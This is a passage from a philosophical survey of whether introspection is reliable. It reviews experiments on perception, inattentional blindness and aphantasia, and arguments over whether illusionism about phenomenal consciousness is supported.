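Schwitzgebel explains people's confidence much as psychologists explain overconfidence about noticing changes. Nobody ever corrects us about our own experience, so we get used to being the only expert on it. But he does not think that every introspective judgement is doubtful in practice. Someone looking straight at a bright red object in good light can hardly be wrong that it looks red to her, just as she can hardly be wrong that the object is there. Severe pain is similarly hard to misjudge. He complains that optimists about introspection rely on these two examples because they are the easiest, and that using only them "rigs the game". Less vivid pains are harder to judge. People confuse a mild pain with an itch or a tingle, and a football player may sincerely deny that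 he is hurt. Schwitzgebel also wonders whether some psychosomatic pains might be sincere beliefs in pains that do not exist, though he offers no evidence that any are.

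## Experiments in which introspective reports prove accurate

Schwitzgebel trusts introspection in the easiest cases, such as seeing a bright red object in good light. Other researchers have tested it with images that people could barely see or could only imagine, and some found it surprisingly accurate.

### Betting on a barely visible pattern

Many psychologists believe that healthy people can perceive things unconsciously, responding correctly to an image they are not aware of seeing. The usual evidence is that someone says she saw nothing and then does better than chance when asked about the image. But "I saw nothing" may mean only that what she saw was too faint to mention. Peters and Lau (2015) avoided this ambiguity in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* by having people bet on their answers.

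In each trial, a person watched two rapid series of noisy images. One series contained a striped pattern, tilted left or right, for a few hundredths of a second. The other contained no pattern. She judged the tilt in both series and bet on the judgement she felt surer of. If she perceived the tilt unconsciously, she would judge it correctly more than half the time but bet on the real pattern only half the time, because judging it would feel the same as guessing when there was no pattern.

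Nine people completed 2,600 trials each, and three of them did a second version with feedback on their bets. As soon as people judged the tilt better than chance, they also bet better than chance. When they got the tilt right 75% of the time, they bet on the real pattern about 69% of the time. Peters and Lau calculated that an ideal observer, making the best use of the same information, would show the same gap, so it need not reflect a failure of introspection. The gap arises because the bet compares two noisy signals, while the tilt judgment depends on only one, and the noise in the empty series is sometimes more convincing.

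The evidence is better at ruling out a large failure of introspection than a small one. The ideal observer explained 56.5% of the variation in people's answers on average. Making its bets less accurate lowered this figure only to 53.9% at worst, and three of the twelve data sets fitted slightly better with a little inaccuracy added. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* describes a newer experiment that also used two intervals and tested whether people could tell which way two lines were misaligned. When the lines appeared for about a millisecond, there were some signs that people could do this without being aware of the misalignment, but the researchers did not consider the evidence conclusive.

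Peters and Lau count a person as aware of the pattern if she is more confident when judging it than when judging a blank, even if she has only a hunch. When they asked people in a control experiment which series looked more visible, the results were much the same. Michel's *Confidence in consciousness research* also defends using confidence to detect conscious perception. But a good bet shows only that someone knows which of her judgements was based on more evidence. She could know this without being able to describe accurately what seeing the pattern was like.

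### Denying what one saw

Psychologists who study inattentional blindness usually ask people whether they noticed anything unusual and assume that those who say "no" saw nothing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in five online experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also flashed on one side. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on, and 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If each of these people either knew the side or guessed blindly, about 27% knew.

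In a larger experiment, the 204 people who were "highly confident" that they had noticed nothing also did better than chance as a group. In another, a green or orange shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. Those who denied noticing the shape did slightly better than chance when asked about its colour and form, but not when asked which side it had been on.

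People also seem to set a high standard for saying they noticed something. In the experiment with the moving shapes, the researchers showed a quarter of the participants no extra shape, and 7% of them said they had noticed one. Among participants who were shown a shape, 29% said they had not noticed it. Some may have been unsure that it counted as unusual, or worried that admitting they had noticed it would suggest they had not been counting properly.

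Subjects in these experiments perceived more than they reported, but their introspection could still have been accurate. A subject who glimpsed the line and said "no" out of caution may have known what her experience was like. If her brain registered the line unconsciously, her "no" was an accurate report of her experience. But if she saw the line dimly and failed to realize it, her introspection missed part of her experience. Nartker and colleagues tentatively favour the view that subjects had some remaining awareness, because they think explicit judgements about what something looked like are normally a sign of conscious perception. Such awareness would also weaken one line of evidence for Graziano's attention schema theory, which relies partly on inattentional blindness to link awareness with attention.

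### Images in the mind's eye

Some people say they cannot picture anything in their mind's eye, a condition called aphantasia. They could be mistaken, if they have mental images like everyone else but are bad at noticing them. Keogh and Pearson tested this in 2018 with 15 people who said they had aphantasia, and later with more than fifty (*Revisiting the blind mind*).

A 2018 experiment described in *Unconscious mental imagery* used binocular rivalry, which occurs when each eye receives a different picture and the person tends to see only one at a time. A letter told participants to imagine either green vertical lines or red horizontal ones for six seconds. They then saw green lines with one eye and red lines with the other. Most people are more likely to see the lines they have just imagined, but participants with aphantasia were not. Showing a bright yellow background while participants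 imagined the lines weakened the effect in the comparison group and made no difference to those with aphantasia.

A later paper, *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia*, reported a similar result. People in the comparison group saw the lines they had imagined 61.3% of the time, compared with 52.6% for 14 people with aphantasia, which was not reliably different from chance. Across both groups, people who rated their imagery as more vivid on a questionnaire tended to show a larger effect, though the correlation was modest (0.43).

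These experiments still depend on people's reports of which lines they saw. *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia* (Kay, Keogh and colleagues, 2022) instead measured pupil responses, which people do not control. Pupils shrink in bright light, and shrink a little when someone imagines a bright object. The researchers showed 42 students and 18 people with aphantasia bright or dark triangles for five seconds. After an eight-second pause for any after-image to fade, they asked the participants to imagine the triangles and rate how vivid the image was.

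In one study, students' pupils were smaller when they imagined bright triangles than when they imagined dark ones, and the difference was larger on trials they rated as more vivid. The pupils of people with aphantasia responded normally to real triangles but showed no significant response to imagined ones. Their pupils did widen when they tried to imagine four triangles instead of one, which suggests they were making an effort. The groups differed in age, but the difference in their pupil responses remained when the researchers took age into account.

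The ratings were less useful for comparing one person with another. Students who gave higher ratings on average did not have larger pupil responses, and neither did those who scored higher on a questionnaire about imagery. People could apparently tell that one image was more vivid than their last, but a rating of 3 did not mean the same thing for every student.

Some evidence does not fit the view that people with aphantasia simply lack imagery. *Mind blindness decoded* (University of New South Wales, 2025) reports that they still activate their visual cortex when they try to visualize something. *Why indecisive trials matter*, an article on how to score the binocular rivalry test, adds that unconscious imagery also seems to affect the result. Someone with aphantasia may be right that she has no mental picture even though her brain does some of the processing involved in making one. In *Neurodiversity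 in mental simulation*, imagining pictures did not affect what people then perceived, however vivid they said their imagery was, but thinking about concepts did. This conflicts with the binocular rivalry results, so the link between reports of imagery and perception is less settled than the earlier experiments suggest.

### Replies to the case against introspection

Peels (2016), in *The empirical case against introspection*, rejects five arguments that scientific research has shown introspection to be unreliable. He thinks several of them do not concern introspection. For example, only 29% of people in a 1942 survey said they dreamed in colour, compared with 81% in a 2003 survey. Schwitzgebel doubts that dreams changed so much, and suspects that the change from black-and-white to colour films affected what people believed about them. Peels answers that people who fill in a questionnaire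 are remembering their dreams, not introspecting them. When researchers in 1962 woke people during the stage of sleep in which most vivid dreams occur, they described 83% of the dreams as containing colour.

Peels gives a similar reply about echoes. Blindfolded people with normal sight can use echoes to judge roughly how far away a wall is, yet most people deny that they can do this. They are wrong about their ability, but not necessarily about how anything sounds to them.

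Another argument is that, if reports of imagery are accurate, people who report vivid imagery should do better at tasks such as mentally rotating shapes. Schwitzgebel lists 21 studies that found no such link, ten that found one and 13 with mixed results. Peels doubts that vividness should help with rotation, and points out that people cannot compare their own images with anyone else's. Kay and colleagues' results support his second point, since participants' ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings.

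Peels's reply to the next argument is less convincing. The psychologist Anthony Marcel asked people to report a faint increase in light by blinking, pressing a button or saying "yes". In the later trials, they detected 78% of the increases by blinking and only 58% by speaking. People often signalled "yes" with their eyes and "no" with a hand on the same trial. Peels says that any kind of perception will be unreliable if researchers make the light faint enough. He adds that the way people report might affect whether they experience the light, in which case both reports could be true. But then the same person would have to both experience and not experience the light at the same moment. Marcel was willing to question whether each person has a unified consciousness, while Peels leaves that question open.

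Peels also considers change blindness and inattentional blindness. He says that a woman who believes she sees a whole page of text sharply at once is wrong about that, but right that it *phenomenally seems* to her that she does. Frankish distinguishes two senses of "seem". If Peels means only that she is inclined to judge that she sees the whole page sharply, his claim is true but does not show that she is right about her experience. If he means that her experience really is of a whole page seen sharply, he is assuming what Schwitzgebel denies. Peels claims only that these arguments fail to show that introspection is unreliable, not that it is reliable.

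In *Introspective Insecurity*, the philosopher Tim Bayne responds to Schwitzgebel by separating two kinds of judgement. People who try the playing-card test are wrong in their general belief, built up over time, that a wide area looks sharp to them. But when they attend to the card at the edge of their vision, they correctly judge that they cannot see it clearly. Schwitzgebel has to trust the second judgement to show that the first is wrong.

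Bayne also thinks that some of Schwitzgebel's questions may have no clear answer. Someone who cannot say whether she feels bored, anxious or irritated may have a mixture of feelings that ordinary words do not separate. He takes the possibility that the philosophers in Santa Cruz were talking past each other more seriously than Schwitzgebel does. He is less confident about mental imagery, where he suspects that some disputes come from introspective error. But he argues that nobody can extend doubts about the hard cases to introspection in general without explaining what makes those cases hard.

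### Whether anyone can calibrate introspection

Bayne thinks that agreement between people's introspective judgements and their perceptual abilities is a reason to trust the judgements. For example, a woman who says she can see a card clearly can usually also name it. Irvine, who treats introspective reports as measurements, is much more pessimistic about what such agreement can show.

Irvine compares introspective reports of clarity with early instruments for measuring temperature. The first instruments showed only that one thing was hotter than another. Scientists then found fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, which let them compare instruments, and later worked out the scale between and beyond these points. People can probably say that one experience is clearer than another, but Irvine argues that there are no fixed points for clarity. Suppose researchers show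 someone a triangle for a twentieth of a second. If the person only has to say whether there was a shape, they will probably rate their experience as clear. If they have to say whether it was a triangle or a square, they will be less confident and will probably give a lower rating, although the triangle presumably looks the same. Even the point at which people report no experience changes with the task and with how researchers reward them.

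Disagreement between introspective reports is not always a sign of error. A thermometer that gives different readings for the same glass of water in a steady state is faulty because the water has one temperature, but Irvine doubts that researchers can always assume experience is this definite. If a man first says that the house he is imagining has four windows and then says he does not know, he may be introspecting badly, or the image may never have had a definite number of windows.

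Researchers can also check reports against behaviour or brain activity, but they must first decide which behaviour or activity goes with consciousness, and theories disagree about that. Researchers usually discard a report that conflicts with the chosen standard, and Irvine thinks a report that agrees with it adds little to what they already accepted. She concludes that introspective reports are unlikely ever to settle the main disputes about consciousness.

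The widely used Perceptual Awareness Scale asks people how clearly they saw something, but it may partly measure confidence, because its lowest category describes answers that feel like mere guesses. Michel argues in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* that researchers who ignore what the scale measures get ambiguous results.

In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, Michel rejects two sceptical arguments that researchers can never calibrate their methods of detecting consciousness. Like consciousness researchers, the scientists who developed thermometers had no independent reading of what they were measuring, but they improved their instruments and theories together. According to *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025), Michel's answer falls short, but researchers could still detect errors by looking for regularities in nature and repeatedly asking what best explains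 them. For example, if reports of seeing a shape usually occurred together with certain abilities and a certain kind of brain activity, a report that occurred without them would be suspect.

This method could show researchers when someone is wrong about having seen a shape, but it would be much harder to use it to check her description of what seeing is like. When a student's pupils respond more strongly to the images he calls vivid, his ratings track the strength of some process in his visual system. They would track it just as well if he believed he was rating the brightness of pictures on an inner screen, and Place would still be right that there is no such screen.

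## What the experiments show about phenomenal properties

The experiments on introspection do not directly settle whether experiences have phenomenal properties, whether they found introspection accurate or mistaken. A student's ratings can track his visual system even if he is wrong about what a mental image is, and someone who wrongly thinks that her whole desk looks sharp can still be right that seeing it has a felt quality. Illusionists nevertheless cite the errors as support, and a few researchers have looked for evidence of the illusion itself.

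### From wrong details to no feel at all

According to Balog, the dispute comes down to how much authority introspection has compared with scientific theorizing. Frankish sides with the theorizing, partly because he thinks there is "abundant evidence of the unreliability of introspection". Spelled out, the argument would run:

1. Introspection is often wrong about the details of experience.
2. So it can be wrong about experience.
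3. So it may be wrong that experiences have phenomenal properties at all.

Experiments that find errors in introspection show only that a larger error is possible, in which introspection misrepresents brain processes as phenomenal. Old sea charts put many islands in the wrong place, and a few showed islands that did not exist. A captain who finds an island ten miles from its charted position learns that the mapmaker was fallible, but she has little reason to think that the next island is imaginary. Similarly, showing that introspection makes the larger error would take separate evidence.

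The errors would support illusionism if they were more likely under illusionism than under realism. But Schwitzgebel, a realist, thinks people are bad at describing their felt experiences, so he expects the same mistakes about peripheral vision as the illusionist Frankish does. The mistakes are therefore almost no help in deciding between their views. They do count against realists who think people can never be wrong about their experience, but few realists now defend a claim that strong.

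Some philosophers think evidence about vision shows that people are under a "grand illusion" about how much they see. Frankish distinguishes this thesis from his own view, which concerns the nature of experience and not its extent. The two views are independent, since someone could think that people see every leaf on a tree in full detail but deny that seeing has a felt quality, or think that people see only a thumbnail-sized patch clearly but that seeing it has a real felt quality.

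Frankish still thinks the findings lend illusionism some support. If people regularly overestimate how much they consciously see, then they can be under a kind of illusion about their own consciousness. This repeats the argument from errors of detail and has the same limits. Frankish also relies on an argument of Dennett's that is more directly against the idea of a phenomenal property.

Dennett imagines a realist watching a picture in which one patch keeps changing colour, with a brief blank between views. She takes some time to notice the change, and Dennett asks whether her phenomenal properties were changing before she did. If she says yes, she admits that they can change without her knowledge, and perhaps they do so all the time. If she says no, they seem to depend on her judgements, as illusionists claim. If she does not know, it is hard to see what could settle the matter.

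The first answer is less of a problem for the realist than Dennett suggests. To notice a change, she has to remember the earlier colour and compare it with the present one, and she could fail at this even if she knows how the patch looks at each moment. But then she has authority only about how things look to her now, as with Dennett's coffee tasters, and she can no longer say with any confidence that red looks the same to her today as it did yesterday.

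Realists also reply, more generally, that a mistake about the detail of an experience presupposes the experience. If a man wrongly thinks that his whole desk looks sharp, the desk must look some way to him, or he would have nothing to be wrong about. Frankish can accept this, because he agrees that the man has a visual experience. The man's judgement could be false simply because his visual system represents fine detail only near the centre of his gaze, which does not require phenomenal properties.

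So the errors do not presuppose phenomenal properties. But the realist is right that none of them is an example of the mistake illusionists have in mind. In each experiment, researchers could check people's reports against an independent standard, such as the number of changes a person noticed or the size of the area in colour. They had no such standard for showing that a person who reported a feel did not have one, and realists and illusionists disagree about what a test of that would look like.

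The visual findings may even be awkward for the thesis. In *Delusions of consciousness*, Blackmore (2016) objects to Frankish's claim that introspection presents complex physical features as simple phenomenal ones. She was one of the first researchers to study change blindness, and she thinks it reveals the opposite mistake, since people believe that their visual world contains much more than it does. An illusionist can hold that introspection makes both mistakes, but evidence that people overestimate what their visual world contains is not evidence that introspection makes complex physical features seem simple.

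### Why good tracking is compatible with distortion

Experiments in which introspection does well don't help realists either. The reason is clearest in *What forms could introspective systems take?* (Kammerer and Frankish 2023), a proposal for research on how humans, animals, artificial intelligences and even aliens might represent their own minds. The paper defines introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control what it is doing. For example, a man who notices that he is itching for an argument can leave the room.

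Kammerer and Frankish distinguish two things an introspective process does. It *discriminates* between states, grouping some and separating others, and it may also *characterize* them as being of some kind. One of their imaginary creatures, the phenomenalist, represents all its inner states as simple feels. To it, a belief about the weather seems as different from a wish for lunch as red does from green. It could sort its states perfectly and use the results to plan its day, even if none of those states had a feel. Kammerer and Frankish add that a radical mischaracterization might sometimes be useful.

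People who bet on the right pattern, or whose pupils respond more strongly to images they call vivid, are good at discriminating between their mental states. The distortion thesis is about how introspection characterizes those states, and it needs some accurate discrimination because it claims that introspection misrepresents brain processes *systematically*. If people's reports of reddish and greenish feels had no stable connection with what happened in their brains, introspection would just be noisy.

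Research on how people discriminate between felt and unfelt states could bear on the dispute in one way. People count a sudden fear as felt and the growth of fingernails as not felt. The illusionists Kammerer and Frankish doubt that this distinction corresponds to any real division in the mind. If neuroscientists found a single physical property that all the felt states shared and all the others lacked, physicalist realists would have a good candidate for phenomenal consciousness. If the felt states shared nothing except their effect on introspection, it would be odd to insist that people had detected a real property. Neither result would be decisive, since introspection could misrepresent a single property as easily as a mixed collection of them.

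### Whether ordinary people believe in phenomenal properties

The distortion thesis predicts that people are strongly inclined to judge that their experiences have phenomenal properties. Psychologists and philosophers can at least investigate whether people outside philosophy make such judgements.

In the best-known study, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010) gave philosophers and non-philosophers short stories about a simple robot with a video camera for eyes. In one story, the robot picked out a red box on instruction. In another, it got an electric shock from a box, let go and moved away. The non-philosophers tended to say that the robot saw red but did not feel pain, while the philosophers tended to deny both. Philosophers count both seeing red and feeling pain as experiences with a felt quality. The non-philosophers did not seem to group them together, and Sytsma and Machery concluded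 that ordinary people lack the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness.

The result is a problem for illusionists who think that introspection presents red and pain in the same way. But "see red" can mean just detecting the colour, in the sense in which an automatic door sees a customer coming, and participants may have meant only this about the robot. The study would then be little evidence about whether they think that red also has a feel, which the robot might lack. Their answers about pain suggest that they thought pain requires more than letting go and moving away, though they may have been thinking of flesh and nerves rather than a quale.

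Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* reviews this claim and others from the same field, including the claim that people widely accept the idea of an unfelt pain. If so, many people do not share Searle's intuition that a pain and the appearance of pain are the same thing. But people who accept unfelt pains may be using "pain" to mean an injury, such as a bruised shin that a footballer notices only after the match. Reuter also reviews the claim that people do not attribute phenomenally conscious states to duplicated hamsters. This points the other way, because someone who thinks that a perfect copy of a hamster's body might feel nothing is close to imagining a zombie.

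*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), a more recent survey, reports that people generally attributed physical properties to digestion but gave mixed judgements about consciousness. People who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to judge that consciousness is not physical. The comparison with digestion is useful because it shows that participants did not resist physical descriptions of everything in the body.

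Díaz (2021), in *Do People Think Consciousness Poses a Hard Problem?*, considers it important to know what drives people's intuition that experience cannot be reduced to physical processes. The link with belief in a soul is relevant to this question, but a correlation fits two explanations. People might learn about souls at church and apply the idea to consciousness, in which case introspection need not have misled them. Or introspection might make consciousness seem non-physical, which might be one reason they find souls believable.

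None of these surveys quite measures belief in phenomenal properties. A participant who says that consciousness is physical may still believe in felt qualities, as Balog does, and one who says it is not physical may be thinking of the soul and have no view about what seeing red feels like.

### The quietist objection

Some philosophers think there is no inclination for illusionists to explain. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, rejects the word "illusion" because an illusion needs an easily described situation that reliably misleads people. If George wrongly thinks his keys are in his briefcase, he is just mistaken, and even a very common mistake, such as the belief that 1 is prime, is not an illusion.

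A magician's ball that vanishes from under a cup meets Mandik's standard for an illusion because it looks impossible to nearly everyone, including people who know there is a trick. He finds nothing similar in introspection. When he looks at something green, his experience does not seem to him to break any law of nature. It may seem strange to someone who thinks hard about how a brain could produce it, but an illusion should not require that much philosophical training.

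This is a good objection to illusionists who say that experience seems magical, but the distortion thesis claims less. A person could judge that coffee has a felt quality without finding this remarkable. Mandik would then ask what she is judging. Illusionists need to explain how the brain represents phenomenal properties, but he thinks they must first say what it represents, as one might say that a picture is of a cow and not a horse. A realist can answer by attending to an experience and saying "properties like *that*". Illusionists seem unable to do this, since they think there is no such property to point at. Frankish thinks they can, provided they take the property to be merely represented, just as a visitor to a gallery can point at a painted saint and say "him" although nobody is there.

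Mandik favors qualia quietism, the view that terms like "qualia" have so little content that it is uninformative to affirm or deny that qualia exist. In a 2025 conference paper, Gorbachev replies that quietists cannot dismiss the idea of introspective distortion as empty without already knowing what qualia are. He also points out that illusionists posit a *disposition* to judge that experiences are phenomenal, which need not lead to an actual belief. In his view, we can learn nothing about this disposition from existing studies of belief.

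The Müller-Lyer lines support him on the last point. Someone who has measured the lines will tell an interviewer that they are equal, so a survey of such people would miss the illusion. But the reply makes the distortion thesis harder to test, and Gorbachev accepts that nobody has proved that the illusion is universal. He concludes that researchers need a new way to find out whether someone has the disposition. He thinks realists need one too, because they often rely on the assumption that almost everyone finds their view obvious.

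Sugar is soluble even if nobody has put it in water, but we know how to test whether it is. A similar test for introspection could start from Frankish's suggestion that people learn the concept of a phenomenal property through a kind of language game. Researchers could use after-images and inverted colours to teach the concept to people who had never met it. With equal care, they could teach another group about an invented property of digestion, supposedly hidden from doctors. If people accepted both ideas equally readily, the teaching would explain their acceptance. If they accepted the first much more readily, something about experience would have to explain the difference, though that something could be real phenomenal properties.

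### Separating introspection from what people say

Such an experiment would still have to rely on what people say. Kammerer and Frankish point out that two people's reports can differ for three reasons. Their experiences may differ, their introspection may work differently, or they may describe the same result using different words and background beliefs. Some linguists hold, for instance, that words for wanting, thinking, knowing and feeling can be translated into any language, but that "experience" has equivalents in fewer languages. A survey about "experience" could therefore produce cultural differences that have nothing to do with introspection.

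One approach is to look for people who perform equally well on a perceptual task but describe their experience of it differently. Kammerer and two colleagues did something like this in 2020, when they used questionnaires and interviews to study whether people judge that they see more than they can report. Participants differed in these judgements but not in perceptual performance. That rules out perceptual ability as the explanation, at least for the abilities tested, but differences in wording or belief could still explain the results.

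One of the commentaries on the programme, *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023), recommends methods that separate a person's capacity for introspection from her bias towards certain answers. For example, two people may be equally good at telling which of their answers are right, even if one gives every answer a higher confidence rating. These methods suit animals, which cannot describe their experiences. But they mainly measure how well a creature discriminates between its states, so a creature that described its states as phenomenal could get the same score as one that described them in the language of neuroscience.

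Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, doubts that there is a single programme here. He argues that the definition of introspection is too general and that a narrower one would lead to different research. This matters for the distortion thesis because Kammerer and Frankish count it as introspection if someone applies a general theory of the mind to herself in the course of acting. Suppose she learned from a book that colours are private inner qualities, and now thinks of the sunset in that way. On their definition, introspection might be misrepresenting her experience, whereas Place would say she had picked up a bad theory. Illusionists who want to disagree with Place need a definition that distinguishes misrepresentation by introspection from a bad theory. Dołęga, in *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, is more favourable and calls the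 framework an attractive tool for evaluating and developing accounts.

### Whether anything weakens the illusion

If a brain process makes people inclined to believe in felt qualities, something might interrupt it. Frankish told Clark that people recognize their experiences directly but tend to think of them as having qualitative feels, and that with practice they might lose this tendency and still recognize their experiences directly. In the terms of the 2023 programme, they would still discriminate between their states but stop mischaracterizing them.

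Blackmore, who has meditated for many years, asked herself and hundreds of students questions such as "Am I conscious now?" The answer is almost always yes, but she thinks that asking the question makes people conscious, as opening a fridge turns on the light. People then conclude that they were conscious all along. Once, while climbing steep steps and attending to the rhythm of her feet, she asked herself what she had been conscious of a moment before. She suddenly remembered in vivid detail that she had looked at her watch two steps earlier. She could not say whether she had been conscious of doing so, and she thinks there is no answer.

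Blackmore also reports that many experienced meditators describe states with no separate observer, in which they can truthfully answer that they are not conscious. The illusion that ends in these states is different from the one the introspective distortion thesis describes. In her view, people are deluded about having a continuous stream of consciousness and a self that watches it. She does not count the cold in her fingers or the green of the trees as delusions. A meditator who had lost all sense of being an observer might still judge that the green had a feel.

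Other meditators describe a state of "pure consciousness" with no particular content. According to Kammerer and Frankish, some writers claim that all meditative techniques lead to this state and that it underlies ordinary experience. That sounds like a stronger belief in consciousness as something special, which illusionists would find less welcome. Other writers think that each tradition leads people to describe their minds differently, perhaps because each teaches different theories. For example, Buddhists who report finding no self are not neutral witnesses if they have studied the doctrine that there is none. Kammerer and Frankish suggest following the same people over time to check whether practice changes their reports of ordinary experience outside meditation.

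The evidence that meditation reduces the illusion of phenomenal properties is very weak. When Frankish suggested in 2016 that meditation and hypnosis might partly dispel it, he cited a book by Blackmore. Her observations come only from herself and her students, without a comparison group, and they concern the self more than how experiences feel.

Depersonalization is the other candidate. People with this disorder feel detached from their minds or bodies, and may say that their feelings seem unreal or absent. *Introspection in the Disordered Mind* (2023), another commentary on the programme, examines the claim that people with depersonalization or schizophrenia are better at introspection than others because their condition reveals normally hidden features of experience. An illusionist might be tempted to say that these patients have noticed the absence of felt qualities.

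Someone who says that his feelings have gone dead is comparing them with what he had before. He still thinks that experiences should have a feel, and is troubled because his do not. That is a phenomenal judgement, which he would presumably not make if he had stopped thinking of experience in those terms. A simpler explanation is that his emotional reactions have weakened and introspection is registering this in the usual way. Realists would say that his felt qualities have faded. Such reports could help to identify the quasi-phenomenal property that introspection responds to, but they are poor evidence that anyone has seen through the illusion.

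### What each account predicts

Tests that compare theories of how the illusion arises would be more decisive. The table lists predictions drawn from the three main kinds of theory: that people mistake a simplified model for the whole truth, that introspection adds a quality, and that people infer such a quality. The theories are not precise enough to strictly imply every prediction, and their defenders might dispute some.

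| | Simplified model | Added quality | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | Young children already have the model, because it helps them to control attention or share reactions. They form the false belief later, when they wonder what lies behind it. | A child is inclined to believe in a feel as soon as she can introspect. | The inclination comes with the idea that appearances can mislead (Kammerer), or with the demand that judgements have reasons (Shabasson). |
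| **Culture** | People everywhere have a similar model but draw different conclusions from it. | People everywhere have much the same inclination, whatever they believe about souls. | The central intuitions are the same everywhere, though people may need a thought experiment to discover them. |
| **Training** | A detailed explanation of the missing mechanism weakens the inclination. | Explanations do not help, but something that changes introspection itself might. | People can come to accept illusionism but still find realism intuitive. |
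| **Brain damage** | Damage to the model disturbs both claims of awareness and the control of attention (Graziano). | Some damage stops people reporting a feel but leaves perception intact. | Damage to the understanding of other minds changes how experience seems (Kammerer), or damage to one module makes people feel fallible about it (Shabasson). |
| **Evidence against** | People who understand the mechanism in full feel as strong a pull as before. | Some groups introspect as well as others but, after the same preparation, have no inclination to believe in a feel. | People who cannot understand other minds have all the usual intuitions (against Kammerer), or most people easily imagine being wrong about a present pain (against both). |

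Graziano's theory does not fit neatly into the first column. If his attention schema describes awareness as a mental essence, understanding attention might not weaken the belief, and his predictions about training would be closer to Pereboom's.

Existing surveys come closest to testing the cultural predictions. If people drew different conclusions from the same model, one would expect mixed opinions about whether consciousness is physical. The other two theories are also compatible with mixed opinions, because people can have an intuition and reject it. To challenge either theory, researchers would have to find people who lack the intuition even after careful preparation.

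Brain damage might separate the theories better, because each implies that something different should go wrong along with people's reports of feeling. Researchers could take patients who say that their experience has gone flat and test their control of attention, their understanding of what other people think, and their reactions to pleasant or painful things. If reports of flatness reliably came with poor control of attention, that would favour Graziano. If they came with weaker reactions, that would favour Frankish's version of the simplified model. If a patient did normally on all these tests, illusionists who think that introspection adds a quality would say that introspection had stopped adding it, while realists would say that the quality itself had gone.
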